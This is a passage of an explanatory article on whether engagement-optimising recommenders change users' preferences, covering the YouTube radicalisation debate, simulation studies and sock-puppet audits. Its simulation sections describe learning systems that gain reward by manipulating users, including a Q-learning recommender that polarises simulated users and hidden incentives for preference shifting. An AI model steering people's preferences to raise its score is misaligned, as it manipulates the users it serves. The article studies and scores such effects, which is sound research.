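# How to tell whether an optimising system is shifting its users' preferences

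## What would count as a system changing what its users want?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a person sees, such as the videos on YouTube's homepage or the posts in a Facebook feed. Companies tune most large recommenders to raise engagement, measured by clicks, watch time, likes and replies. Since the late 2010s, critics have charged that these systems change people's tastes as well as serve them. Most of the argument has been about YouTube and political extremism.

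### The charge against YouTube

The charge grew out of a few small demonstrations. Weeks after the 2016 US presidential election, Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer who had worked on YouTube's recommender, published an analysis of the videos it suggested after searches for Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. The Markup's *Investigating YouTube's Ideological "Rabbit Hole"* (2022) reports that more than 80% of the suggested videos favoured Trump, whichever candidate the search was for.

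Tufekci's *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer* (2018) is the best-known version of the charge. She had watched Trump rallies for an article and noticed YouTube autoplaying white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. So she opened another account, watched Clinton and Bernie Sanders, and soon got left-leaning conspiracy videos about the September 11 attacks. Videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. She argued that YouTube earns more the longer people stay, and that stronger material seems to keep them there. Most of the essay concerns what YouTube recommended, but one passage compares the site to a restaurant that keeps serving sugar and fat until "our tastes adjust" and the diners ask for more. That is a claim about what people want, and she could not test it with her two accounts, which showed only what the site offered.

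A year later, The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019) followed one viewer, Caleb Cain, through a log of more than 12,000 videos and 2,500 searches. In late 2014 YouTube recommended him a self-help video by Stefan Molyneux, a talk-show host with a political agenda. By the end of 2016 Cain, once a liberal, was watching mostly far-right channels. In 2018 videos by left-wing creators began to appear among his recommendations, and they helped draw him away from the far right. But Cain had dropped out of college and was broke and depressed when he found Molyneux, and he later took a warehouse job where he could play YouTube all day.

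YouTube had meanwhile changed its recommender. In January 2019 it announced that it would recommend less "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking its rules without doing so, such as videos claiming the earth is flat. The change applied to under 1% of videos, started in the United States, and left the videos available in search and to subscribers. By December the company had made more than 30 such changes. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported that the result was an average 70% drop in US watch time of this material from "non-subscribed recommendations", comparing four weeks in September and October with January. Because the figure covers only viewing that came from those recommendations, it doesn't show whether viewers lost interest or found the videos some other way.

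YouTube officials also told the New York Times that the charge was backwards. In their internal tests, they said, people who watched one extreme video then got more moderate recommendations, on average. They declined to share the data.

So the public had some informal tests, one man's life story and a company's unpublished numbers. More evidence of these kinds would not have helped much. YouTube holds the recommendation records and changed the system during the dispute, so nobody outside the company can rerun the version Cain used. Even complete records would not show what he would have watched, and come to want, if the recommendations had been different. Resolving the dispute therefore depends on finding a kind of study that could supply this missing information.

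### How a recommender works

YouTube recommends videos mainly on the homepage and in the "Up Next" panel beside a playing video. In both places, the software estimates how likely a person is to click on, keep watching or enjoy each of many candidate videos. It then shows her a slate, the set of items on offer at one moment, and records what she does with it. It uses that record to make its next estimate.

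What the system estimates has changed over the years. YouTube says it learned in 2011 that a click does not mean a person watched the video, and that views fell by 20% when it added watch time in 2012. Later it added surveys that ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. Few people answer, so a model predicts the ratings everyone else would have given.

A more recent component shows the cycle in detail. He, Heldt and colleagues (2025), in *PLUM*, describe a language model, in production at YouTube, that picks candidates out of a collection of billions of videos. Each video has a short code, $c_1, \dots, c_L$. The model reads a person's watch history and current context and predicts, piece by piece, the code of the video she will click next. For each click in the logs, training minimises

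$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{L} r(\text{user}, \text{video}) \cdot \log P(c_t \mid \text{context}, \text{history}, c_1, \dots, c_{t-1}),$$

where $r$ is a reward that engineers have designed by hand to mark some clicks as worth more than others. Minimising the sum makes the clicked video more probable for people with similar histories, and the push is stronger where the reward is high.

The formula has no separate term for what the viewer will want next month. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, make the general point that standard engagement measures assign no value, positive or negative, to a change in preferences. A system could completely change someone's tastes and still score well if she stayed engaged. Whether optimisation favours such changes is a question for formal models.

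### Four links

For the restaurant story to be true, four things have to happen in turn.

1. *Exposure.* The system recommends different things from those the person would otherwise have seen.
2. *Consumption.* She opens, watches or reads different things as a result.
3. *Preference.* Having done so, she comes to want different things.
4. *Learning.* The system records her new choices and adjusts its recommendations, which leads back to exposure.

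Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, similarly sort the research into the supply of recommendations, the demand for content, and the effects of consumption on preferences and attitudes. They found few studies designed to connect all three.

Any step in this chain can fail to lead to the next. A person can ignore a recommendation, or watch an extreme video out of curiosity and dislike it. A step can also happen without the one before it. People reach videos through search, subscriptions and links from friends, and if a flatmate borrows someone's account, the system adjusts to a taste the owner never had. And exposure can affect a person even if she watches nothing. In the model that Carroll and colleagues use, the slate itself can alter a person's state of mind, for instance by changing what she expects to find on the site.

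Most of the early evidence concerns links other than preference. Chaslot and Tufekci collected evidence about exposure, and YouTube's 70% figure measures consumption. Cain's testimony does concern preference, but it includes no comparison.

### What a preference is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison in which a person prefers X to Y. From here on, a preference means what a person would choose, or value more, among a fixed set of options and with fixed information. Fixing both helps in studying how preferences change, because a person's choices can also change when her options change or when she learns something.

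Suppose a viewer, Dana, used to watch cooking videos in the evening and now watches an hour of political commentary. That hour is her *behaviour*. She has a *preference* for commentary if she would choose it over cooking videos when offered both, with a fair idea of what each contained. She may also have acquired a *belief*, such as that crime is rising. Her *attitude* to the police may have become warmer. *Attitudes* (Tormala and Rucker, 2025) defines an attitude as the extent to which a person views something positively or negatively, so an attitude can concern a single thing, whereas a preference compares at least two. She may also be angry tonight, which is a *mood* and could be gone by morning.

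Behaviour is the hardest of these to separate from preference, and some economists have chosen not to. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences through choices, without reference to the mind. The opposing view is that preferences are states of mind and choices are actions. In practice, recommenders follow Samuelson, inferring what people like mostly from what they do. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) reports that the industry has widely dropped users' own ratings because they predict behaviour less well, though YouTube's star surveys are an exception.

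It is hard to infer what people want from what they do, because people do things they would rather not do. If Dana is still watching at two in the morning, she may prefer commentary to sleep, or she may prefer sleep and be failing to act on it. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer cannot work out both a person's preferences and how rationally she pursues them from her behaviour alone, unless the observer adds assumptions about what she ought to want. Asking Dana directly is also unreliable, because people misreport their preferences and the wording of a question can sway the answer.

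More subtly, a change in belief can look like a change in preference. Someone who buys fluoride toothpaste to avoid cavities will stop if she no longer believes that fluoride works, though she wants healthy teeth as much as ever. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that much of what looks like changing taste, including fashion, addiction and the effects of advertising, comes from people with stable preferences responding to new information, prices and incomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives reasons to doubt that this explains every case, including the experience of outgrowing childhood pleasures. Still, finding that Dana chooses differently doesn't rule out this explanation, and distinguishing taste from belief and habit requires separate tests.

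Few studies of recommenders measure preference in this strict sense. Most use a stand-in, such as the slant of the recommended videos, the time people spend on a channel, or their answers to a survey about gun control. A stand-in may be good evidence of one step in the process, such as what the system recommends, but weak evidence of the next, such as what people watch.

### Two futures for the same person

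A preference shift is the difference between the preferences a person has after using a system and those she would have had without it, or with another system. If $u(\pi)$ stands for Dana's preferences in December after a year with recommender $\pi$, and $u(\pi_0)$ for her preferences in the same December after a year with the alternative $\pi_0$, the shift is the difference between $u(\pi)$ and $u(\pi_0)$. Her preferences at the start of the year are not part of the comparison, because people's tastes change even without the system. Carroll and colleagues call a comparison with a person's starting preferences "very crude" for that reason.

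One of the two Decembers never happens, so no log contains it. It is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same person under the alternative.

Suppose Dana watches two extreme videos in January, ten in June and thirty in December. Perhaps her brother joined a political movement in February and talks about it at dinner. She searches for the speakers he mentions, and YouTube records the searches and fills her recommendations with similar videos. She would have found these speakers without a recommender, and by December she would have wanted to hear them just as much. In this case the recommender caused none of the change in her preferences, although her exposure, consumption and preference all rose together.

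Now suppose there is no brother. After each video, Up Next offers one a little harsher, and Dana clicks because she is curious. By December she would choose one of these harsher videos even from a list someone else had drawn up. Had she never seen the recommendations, she would still be watching what she liked in January, so the shift is large. Yet her viewing record could be identical in both cases.

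The brother is an example of confounding, in which a common cause of exposure and outcome makes them move together without one causing the other. Recommenders are unusually prone to it because they are built to predict tastes. Checking whether the recommendation came before the viewing does not help much either. YouTube's own example is a tennis fan who gets jazz videos because other fans of the same tennis videos enjoy jazz. The recommendation comes before the first jazz video, but the tennis fan may already have liked jazz. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) describes what people watch as an unobserved mixture of their preferences and the platform's design, each influencing the other.

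A line of algebra shows what goes wrong when researchers simply compare heavy users of recommendations with everyone else. Let $Y(1)$ be a person's outcome with the recommendations and $Y(0)$ her outcome without them. The difference between the two groups' averages is then

$$\underbrace{E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid \text{heavy users}]}_{\text{effect of the recommendations}} + \underbrace{E[Y(0) \mid \text{heavy users}] - E[Y(0) \mid \text{others}]}_{\text{difference that was there anyway}}.$$

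The right-hand term includes causes such as the brother. Researchers can try to shrink it by comparing people of the same age, politics and past viewing, but this only accounts for causes they have thought of and measured.

Randomisation removes it by design. If a coin flip decides who gets the recommendations, people with persuasive brothers and people about to lose their jobs land in both groups about equally often. With enough people, the right-hand term averages out to zero, leaving the average effect. Randomisation cannot recover Dana's own counterfactual, and an average near zero is compatible with large effects on a few people. It also does nothing to improve the outcome measure. An experiment that assigns recommendations at random but counts clicks still tests consumption rather than preferences.

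Because surveys use different scales, experimenters often report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ on an outcome. If ratings of a party on a 100-point scale have an SD of 20 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is two points. If the ratings follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

### Compared with what?

The definition of a shift doesn't specify the alternative $\pi_0$, and the sign of the shift can depend on which alternative is chosen. Megan Brown, a researcher at New York University who has studied YouTube's recommendations, told The Markup that arguments about engagement-based ranking often skip the question of what the alternative is. She pointed out that every feed follows some rule, whether it ranks by engagement, keyword or time.

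Suppose one in ten of the videos Dana's recommender shows her is extreme. A chronological feed, which lists posts from the accounts she follows, newest first, might show her two in ten if she already follows several extreme channels. A page of the site's most popular videos, roughly what YouTube offered in its early days, might show her none. The recommender therefore moderates her exposure compared with the chronological feed but makes it more extreme compared with the page of popular videos.

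A baseline with no recommender is hard to define, because Dana would still search, subscribe and follow links. Carroll and colleagues would ideally use the way her tastes would develop if she could see and weigh everything available. No one can do that, so they use a recommender that picks at random instead. A company deciding what to launch will care more about how its system compares with a different ranking of the same videos. YouTube's 2019 figures are a comparison of this kind, between its system before and after the changes.

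Researchers have used these designs to get at some part of the missing comparison:

- *Simulations*: researchers write down a rule for how tastes respond to slates and run a recommender on artificial users.
- *Audits*: automated accounts that imitate users, known as sock puppets, watch videos to a script while researchers record the recommendations.
- *Browsing panels*: people agree to let researchers record the sites and videos they visit over months.
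- *Browser extensions*: volunteers install software that captures what a site recommended to them as well as what they opened.
- *Counterfactual bots*: several bots replay one real person's viewing history, after which one keeps copying her and the others follow only the recommendations.
- *Platform experiments*: users get an algorithmic or a chronological feed at random, on the platform itself.
- *Independent ranking experiments*: researchers reorder a real feed, or build their own video site, and assign people to different versions at random.
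- *Chatbot experiments*: people talk with chatbots that researchers have assigned at random, and then report what they think or choose.

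## Why might an optimising system change preferences, and what do simulations show?

The main reason to expect recommenders to change preferences is an argument about incentives, which applies even if nobody at the company wants the change. Researchers have worked the argument out with causal diagrams and with simulated users, whose preferences they can look up at any moment. They can also run the same simulated user through the same year twice under different conditions and compare the user's preferences at the end.

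### The incentive

A recommender's score depends on engagement, and some preferences produce more engagement than others. Carroll and colleagues give two possible reasons: a site may hold more content for some tastes, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. A system can therefore raise its score by finding what people already like, or by moving them towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. If training rewards the system for engagement that comes much later, and the data are enough to learn which early recommendations lead to it, training will favour whichever method scores higher.

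Suppose a system will recommend 30 videos to Dana. She clicks on 40% of cooking videos and 20% of political commentary, but after ten commentary videos she would click on 70% of any further ones. Thirty cooking videos would get 12 clicks on average. Thirty commentary videos would get 2 clicks from the first ten and 14 from the rest, for a total of 16. A system that maximises total clicks will show her commentary, even though she starts out liking cooking better.

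A system that counts only the next click would show her cooking every time, because 40% beats 20%. Engineers can set the horizon with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The system then maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the engagement at step $t$. At $\gamma = 0$ only the present recommendation counts, and researchers call such a system myopic, or short-sighted. Near 1, a click next month counts almost as much as a click now. Long-horizon recommenders usually come from reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions raise the total reward.

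Designers specify the score a system should raise, but not how it should raise it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a system scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Its designers hope it will get better at predicting, but its accuracy also rises if users become easier to predict. The same thing can happen wherever training relies on human feedback, as it does for many chatbots.

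Real platforms differ in how much weight they give to later engagement. *RecoMind* (2025) describes moving an established system from ordinary prediction to reinforcement learning as costly and risky, and its own method optimises within a single session. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how engineers at Pinterest estimate long-term value from what a user does soon after a recommendation, giving less credit to later actions. They also reward some kinds of exploration, because they found that keeping users depends partly on helping them find new uses for the site. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that when YouTube ran live tests of a reinforcement learning component within a larger recommender, watch time changed by less than 1%.

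### Short-sighted systems can shift preferences too

Setting $\gamma$ to zero removes the reward for shaping Dana's future tastes, but her tastes can still change as a side effect. If she slightly prefers cooking, a short-sighted system shows her cooking. If seeing more of it makes her like it more, the system next predicts a stronger preference for cooking.

Facebook (2021) simulated a loop of this kind with synthetic and real data sets. Over time, the system became more likely to recommend items similar to those a user had first liked. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022), a greedy recommender, which always shows the item with the highest predicted engagement, moved simulated preferences all the way to the item it kept recommending.

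Krueger and colleagues found a less obvious way that a system might come to shift preferences. They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would raise the score, and *hidden* if the learner would not pick up that behaviour even with unlimited training. They built a small game to test whether short-sightedness keeps incentives hidden. At each step, a learner either cooperates, which loses half a point now and gains one point at the next step, or defects. A fully short-sighted learner ($\gamma = 0$) should always defect, and a simple one did.

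The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and at intervals replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best. The learners now often cooperated. Each still adjusted only to its present reward, but a learner that happened to cooperate regularly collected the delayed points, so it scored well and was copied. Learners using Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will bring, kept cooperating in three runs out of five even without population-based training. A learner's present action usually matched its previous one, so its estimate of the reward for cooperating now included points that came from having cooperated before.

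A company could create a similar outer process by training several short-sighted recommenders and keeping the one that retains the most users after a month. Krueger and colleagues tested only automated selection, so this is an extrapolation. Still, an outsider cannot tell whether the whole system is short-sighted just by learning that its model predicts the next click. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) likewise warns that it is not always obvious whether a system is truly myopic.

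Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. Showing a topic in the top position always raised a user's interest in it, and users who cared little for the top article became less likely to return. This design guaranteed some drift, so the experiment tested whether population-based training would add to it. Over 20 trials, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner and moved users' interests faster and further. It increased drift only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, and below that level it produced less drift than ordinary training. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions, had largely fixed the problem in the game but did not work here.

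Users also left, and after a few hundred steps usually only one type remained. If users leave a real site in this way, the average viewer could become more extreme without anyone's preferences changing, so a study of preference shifts has to follow the same people over time.

### A recommender that learns to polarise

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, asked whether the recommender designs in recent research would let a system learn this sort of influence. They began with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which. In the simplest version, a recommendation $A$ changes the system's record of the user's clicks, $S$, and that change determines the reward $R$.

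They argue that this version leaves something out. Suppose Alice and Bob have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice cares about politics, whereas Bob's friends were in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs another variable, $\theta$, for interests that the record doesn't capture. Since reading can change people's interests, there must also be an arrow from the recommendation to $\theta$, which creates the path

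$$A_t \rightarrow \theta_{t+1} \rightarrow S_{t+2} \rightarrow R_{t+1}.$$

A recommendation can affect a later reward by changing the person. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering *learnable* when this causal path exists and the system can gain by using it. A system *exploits* tampering if its policy (its rule for choosing recommendations) differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on interests. A system may still fail to learn a learnable strategy, for instance because training stops too early.

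To test whether a system would exploit the path, they simulated a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point per click. They modelled five users. The "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Based on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation, they assumed that each right-wing recommendation would, on average, raise a left-wing user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles, up to 75%. They assumed the reverse for right-wing users and no change for centrists.

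They trained the recommender with Q-learning and ran it 10,000 times on each user. For left-wing users, it mostly recommended left-wing and centrist articles in the first quarter of the session, which revealed their leanings. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. For the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and gave the centrist what he already liked. The same pattern appeared with users it was not trained on.

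A rough calculation shows why the system would recommend right-wing articles first. If each one multiplies the strong left user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by 1.2 (an illustrative figure), four of them raise that chance from 40% to the 75% limit. Showing those four loses about 1.2 clicks compared with showing left-wing articles instead. Each left-wing article after that gains 0.35 of a click, so four more recommendations make up the loss.

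Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a cruder policy, which recommends at random for the first ten steps and then sticks with the most successful source. It scored about as well. They take this to mean that a recommender could do nearly as well without tampering, and so they find it more worrying that training kept producing policies that tamper. But about three of the ten random recommendations would come from the opposing side, and at the illustrative rate those three would raise the strong left user's 40% to 69%. Because the crude policy also polarises people, though by accident, its score is weak evidence of how well a harmless policy would do.

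The simulation shows that a standard learning method can find an indirect strategy that works by changing users' preferences, if one exists. Whether one exists on a real platform depends on how well the polarisation rule describes real users, and Kasirzadeh and Evans describe the rule as greatly simplified. The rule can also only strengthen users' leanings, so no left-wing user could come to prefer the right.

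### Scoring a shift

Carroll and colleagues wanted companies to be able to estimate such effects before launching a recommender. They represent a person's preferences at time $t$ as a list of numbers, the vector $u_t$, and each item as a vector $x_t$ of the same length. Engagement is the dot product of the two vectors, $u_t^\top x_t$. If Dana's preferences are 0.8 for cooking and 0.4 for commentary, a pure cooking video $(1, 0)$ scores 0.8 and a pure commentary video $(0, 1)$ scores 0.4.

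Logs don't record a user's current preferences, $u_t$, so the researchers train a neural network on past slates and choices to estimate them from the user's history. An assumed choice model turns that estimate into a prediction of what the user will pick from the next slate. Training compares the prediction with the actual choice and adjusts the network.

The researchers can use the trained network to simulate a recommender that nobody has launched. The new recommender produces a slate, the network simulates the user's choice, and both are added to the history before the next round. The researchers average the results over many runs. To estimate what would have happened under a different system from the start, they use a second network to infer the person's initial preferences from later behaviour, then simulate forwards from those preferences.

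They then compare the result with a path they are willing to trust, which they call a safe shift. Their main candidate is the "natural" shift, meaning how preferences would develop under a recommender that picks at random. The distance between the two is

$$D = \sum_t E\left[(x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\pi} - (x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right],$$

where $x_t^{\pi}$ is the item the person chooses under recommender $\pi$, $u_t^{\pi}$ is her preferences under that recommender, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is her preferences on the safe path. The formula takes the items she chose and calculates how much less she would have valued them if her tastes had developed naturally.

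Suppose Dana picks a commentary video at each of three steps. Her preferences below are for cooking and commentary, in that order.

| Step | With the recommender | With random slates | Value of her choice, with minus without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.4) | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 |
| 2 | (0.7, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.9) | (0.7, 0.5) | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |

The last column adds up to $D = 0.6$. Measured against her starting preferences, the total would be 0.7, which includes the small drift towards commentary that would have happened anyway.

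$D$ can miss a shift when gains and losses cancel, or when someone loses interest in things she no longer chooses. For example, if Dana had picked a cooking video at the third step, that row would read 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, and $D$ would be zero, although her preferences had moved exactly as much. Carroll and colleagues say that other measures could replace $D$.

A high $D$ doesn't mean the shift was bad, either. A recommender that introduced Dana to chess and left her with a lifelong love of it would also score high. Carroll and colleagues accept this because they intend the measure as a warning to look more closely.

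The approach was tested on simulated users whose tastes are points on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Users with tastes near 80 or 270 degrees choose less randomly, especially near 270, which makes them more rewarding to serve. When recommendations were random, most users drifted towards 80. The long-horizon recommender drove them to 270, and the short-sighted one pushed them the same way but less strongly. A third recommender, also long-horizon, earned extra reward when users' choices would have suited their initial and natural preferences.

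The table gives totals that Carroll and colleagues averaged over 1,000 simulated runs. Subtracting the second column from the first gives $D$.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value of the same choices under natural preferences | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

The long-horizon system earned the most engagement, and its users came to choose things they would have disliked without its influence. Penalising the system for shifting preferences removed over 90% of the shift but also reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that reduction slight, though a company that depends on advertising might disagree.

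### What the estimator takes for granted

Carroll and colleagues calculated the figures in that table using the simulation's own rules for how preferences change, but a company would have only its logs. When they repeated the evaluation with the network they had trained on logs, the estimated $D$ was 3.53 instead of 8.58 for the long-horizon recommender, and 1.54 instead of 0.71 for the penalised one. The network still ranked the two correctly, but it missed more than half of the larger shift, even in a simulation the researchers had built themselves.

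Part of the difficulty is the choice model. Carroll and colleagues assume that a user always picks something, and that her chance of picking an item rises exponentially with how much she values it. They need some such assumption because different preferences can produce the same clicks. Moderate errors in the choice model did little harm to the network's estimates, but larger errors made them worse. On real data, a company could check whether the model predicts clicks well, but not whether it is right about the preferences behind them.

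The logs also need enough variety. In the simulation, half of the training data came from a recommender that picked at random among many kinds of slate, and the other half came from one that showed an even mix of everything 80% of the time. This data is close to ideal for predicting what a random recommender would do. A commercial log comes mostly from systems tuned for engagement, and it may include no users who saw anything like random slates for a month. Carroll and colleagues hope that companies' past systems have been varied enough.

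A related problem is that the simulated recommenders choose slates using only past slates and choices, which the network also has. A real recommender may also use searches, such as the ones Dana's brother prompted. A network without data on those searches could wrongly attribute Dana's new interest to the videos that resulted from them. Using a more powerful network would not remove this confounding.

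The last assumption is about the users. Carroll and colleagues adapted a theory from economics in which people drift towards preferences they think will be convenient, given what they expect to see. A user who keeps getting commentary comes to like it because she expects more of it. Carroll and colleagues also say they chose the setting so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate.

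Other rules lead to different results. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* includes users who like an item more when it is better than they expected and less when it is worse. A greedy recommender first strengthens one of their tastes, but then their expectations catch up, they get bored, and the taste collapses until another takes its place. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to protect their existing preferences, whereas earlier models had assumed that people consume everything recommended to them. The same recommender could therefore look dangerous or fairly harmless depending on which rule the researchers pick.

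Language models can simulate users without a hand-written rule for how preferences change. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated users were shown only action and horror films and rated 500 randomly chosen films along the way. They came to rate the over-represented genres higher, mainly after more than 20 pages of recommendations. The designers regard this as successfully reproducing a known human tendency to like what is familiar. But a language model is trained on many descriptions of how people behave, and may be repeating them. The result is only as reliable as the simulated users' resemblance to real viewers, which the designers say needs more validation.

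### Capping the shift

If a company could measure divergence from a baseline, it could also limit it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a rule of this kind for AI systems in general. At each step they measure the gap $\Delta_t$ between a person's expected preferences under the system and under a baseline policy. A system is acceptable only if

$$\sum_t \Delta_t \le B \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max} \text{ for every } t,$$

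where $B$ is a total budget for influence and $\delta_{\max}$ is a cap at each step.

For Dana, adding up the absolute differences between her two sets of preferences gives gaps of 0, 0.3 and 0.6. The recommender stays within a budget of 1 but exceeds a cap of 0.5 at the third step. Unlike in $D$, a change in one taste cannot cancel a change in another, because absolute differences are never negative.

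Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how fast preferences move, but as written it limits how far apart the two paths can be at any moment. It would allow a sudden jump of 0.5 but reject a drift that took a year to reach 0.6. To limit speed, the rule would have to cap how much the gap changes from one step to the next. The budget also has an odd effect, since a single lasting shift of 0.1 uses it up in ten steps even if nothing else changes.

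The proposal leaves the baseline, the measure of distance and both limits for others to choose. It suggests that the right comparison for an educational system might be a human tutor. It includes no data, and enforcing it would first require an estimator that works on real people.

### From simulated users to real logs

This research shows that a system can have an incentive to change its users' preferences, and that ordinary training methods can produce systems that act on it. It also provides a way to score the resulting shift. It does not measure a shift in any real person, and no published study appears to have applied Carroll and colleagues' estimator to a commercial platform's logs.

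Some later studies use real data. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), whose team includes researchers at Meta, looked for policies that balance clicks against how much harmful content users consume. Their simulation started from real film data, but the way users' interests then changed was still a modelling assumption. *Assessing Preference Manipulation in Amazon's Recommender System* used data from Amazon's book recommender and a different measure, Barrier-to-Exit, which concerns how hard it is for someone to move away from an established preference. The barrier grew over time, but the study found no "smoking gun" for manipulation.

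The most promising data for the estimator may be KuaiRand, a public set of logs from the Chinese video app Kuaishou, which inserted randomly chosen videos into people's ordinary feeds. *When Category Means Move* (2026) analysed 893,793 records of these insertions from 26,998 users, or about 33 each. Because the videos were chosen at random, a model could learn from people's responses to them without the usual confounding. But the ordinary recommender still chose the rest of each person's feed, and the periods that the study compares run only from 22 April to 8 May. The data can therefore show how people respond to an occasional random video, but not what they would come to want after months of random slates, which is what the natural baseline requires.

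## What can audits with automated accounts show?

An audit tests a real recommender with artificial users, whereas in a simulation both are artificial. Researchers change one part of an automated account's script at a time to see how this affects YouTube's recommendations. They don't need the company's logs or cooperation.

### How to build an audit

*How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand, 2024) divides auditing into three steps. Suppose researchers want to know whether YouTube leads conservative viewers towards more extreme videos.

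1. *Create and train the sock puppets.* Each puppet gets its own account or browser profile and watches, say, 100 conservative videos, so that YouTube has a history to work from. Other puppets watch liberal videos.
2. *Follow a path.* Each puppet opens a starting video, called the seed, and software saves the recommendations beside it. The puppet then applies a click rule, such as always opening the first recommendation, and repeats this at each new video. The seed is at depth 0, the next video at depth 1, and so on.
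3. *Score and compare.* The researchers score the political slant of the recommendations at each depth, then compare the groups of puppets.

Scoring takes the most judgement. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), looked up who had tweeted each video and which well-known partisans those people followed. If they followed $R$ right-wing and $L$ left-wing figures, the video's slant is

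$$\text{slant} = \frac{R - L}{R + L}.$$

With 30 right-wing figures and 10 left-wing ones, the slant is (30 − 10)/40, or +0.5, on a scale from −1 to +1. Haroon and colleagues call a slant of +0.6 or more "very right".

This score measures who shares a video, not how extreme it is. A Republican senator's speech on farm subsidies could score close to +1 if only Republicans tweeted it. Auditors therefore also count recommendations to channels that researchers have listed as radical or conspiratorial.

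### Two audits without a viewing history

In 2019, two teams collected YouTube's recommendations without logging in or building up a viewing history, and came to nearly opposite conclusions.

In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues sorted 349 channels into four groups. The Alt-right channels promoted white supremacist ideas. The Alt-lite channels rejected white supremacy but entertained ideas associated with it. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consisted of academics and podcasters, such as Jordan Peterson and Joe Rogan, who discuss controversial subjects. The fourth group was ordinary media, for comparison. The researchers recorded the videos YouTube recommended beside each video and the channels it recommended on each channel's page. They then simulated a viewer who follows these links at random for five steps.

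About 4% of simulated walks that started at an Alt-lite channel and followed channel recommendations came across an Alt-right channel, as did 1.5% of those that started at an Intellectual Dark Web channel. When the walks followed video recommendations instead, the Alt-lite figure was only about 0.05%, or one walk in 2,000. Even that is an overestimate, because the simulated viewer never left the 349 channels, whereas over 75% of the video recommendations pointed to other channels.

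The same study's 72 million comments provide stronger evidence of movement. Ribeiro and colleagues looked in 2018 for people who in 2017 had commented only on Alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web videos. About 12% of those they found had commented on an Alt-right video, compared with under 5% of people who had started on the media channels. Roughly 40% of the people commenting on Alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on the two milder groups' videos.

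These traces follow real people for years, unlike a sock puppet's path. But a comment doesn't show whether its writer reached the video through a recommendation, a search or a link on another site. The 12% also leaves out anyone who stopped commenting on these channels, some of whom may have lost interest in this kind of politics altogether. Ribeiro and colleagues put the 12% at more than 60,000 people, which implies that they found only around half a million of the 1.25 million they started with. They call the traces strong evidence of radicalisation on YouTube, but say the traces give little insight into its causes.

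Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019), in *Algorithmic Extremism*, classified 816 political channels and estimated how often YouTube showed viewers of one channel a recommendation for another:

$$\text{impressions}_{A \to B} = (\text{share of A's recommendations that go to B}) \times (\text{A's views}) \times 10.$$

The 10 stands for the top ten recommendations beside each video. If a channel has 1,000 views and a fifth of its recommendations go to Fox News, Fox News gets 2,000 impressions.

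YouTube almost never recommended channels promoting white identity or conspiracy theories. Its recommendations led to 5.5 million more impressions from conspiracy channels to partisan right-wing channels, chiefly Fox News, than in the other direction. Popularity alone wouldn't produce this imbalance, because if YouTube recommended every channel in proportion to its views, the flows between any two channels would cancel out. Ledwich and Zaitsev concluded that YouTube steers people away from extremism.

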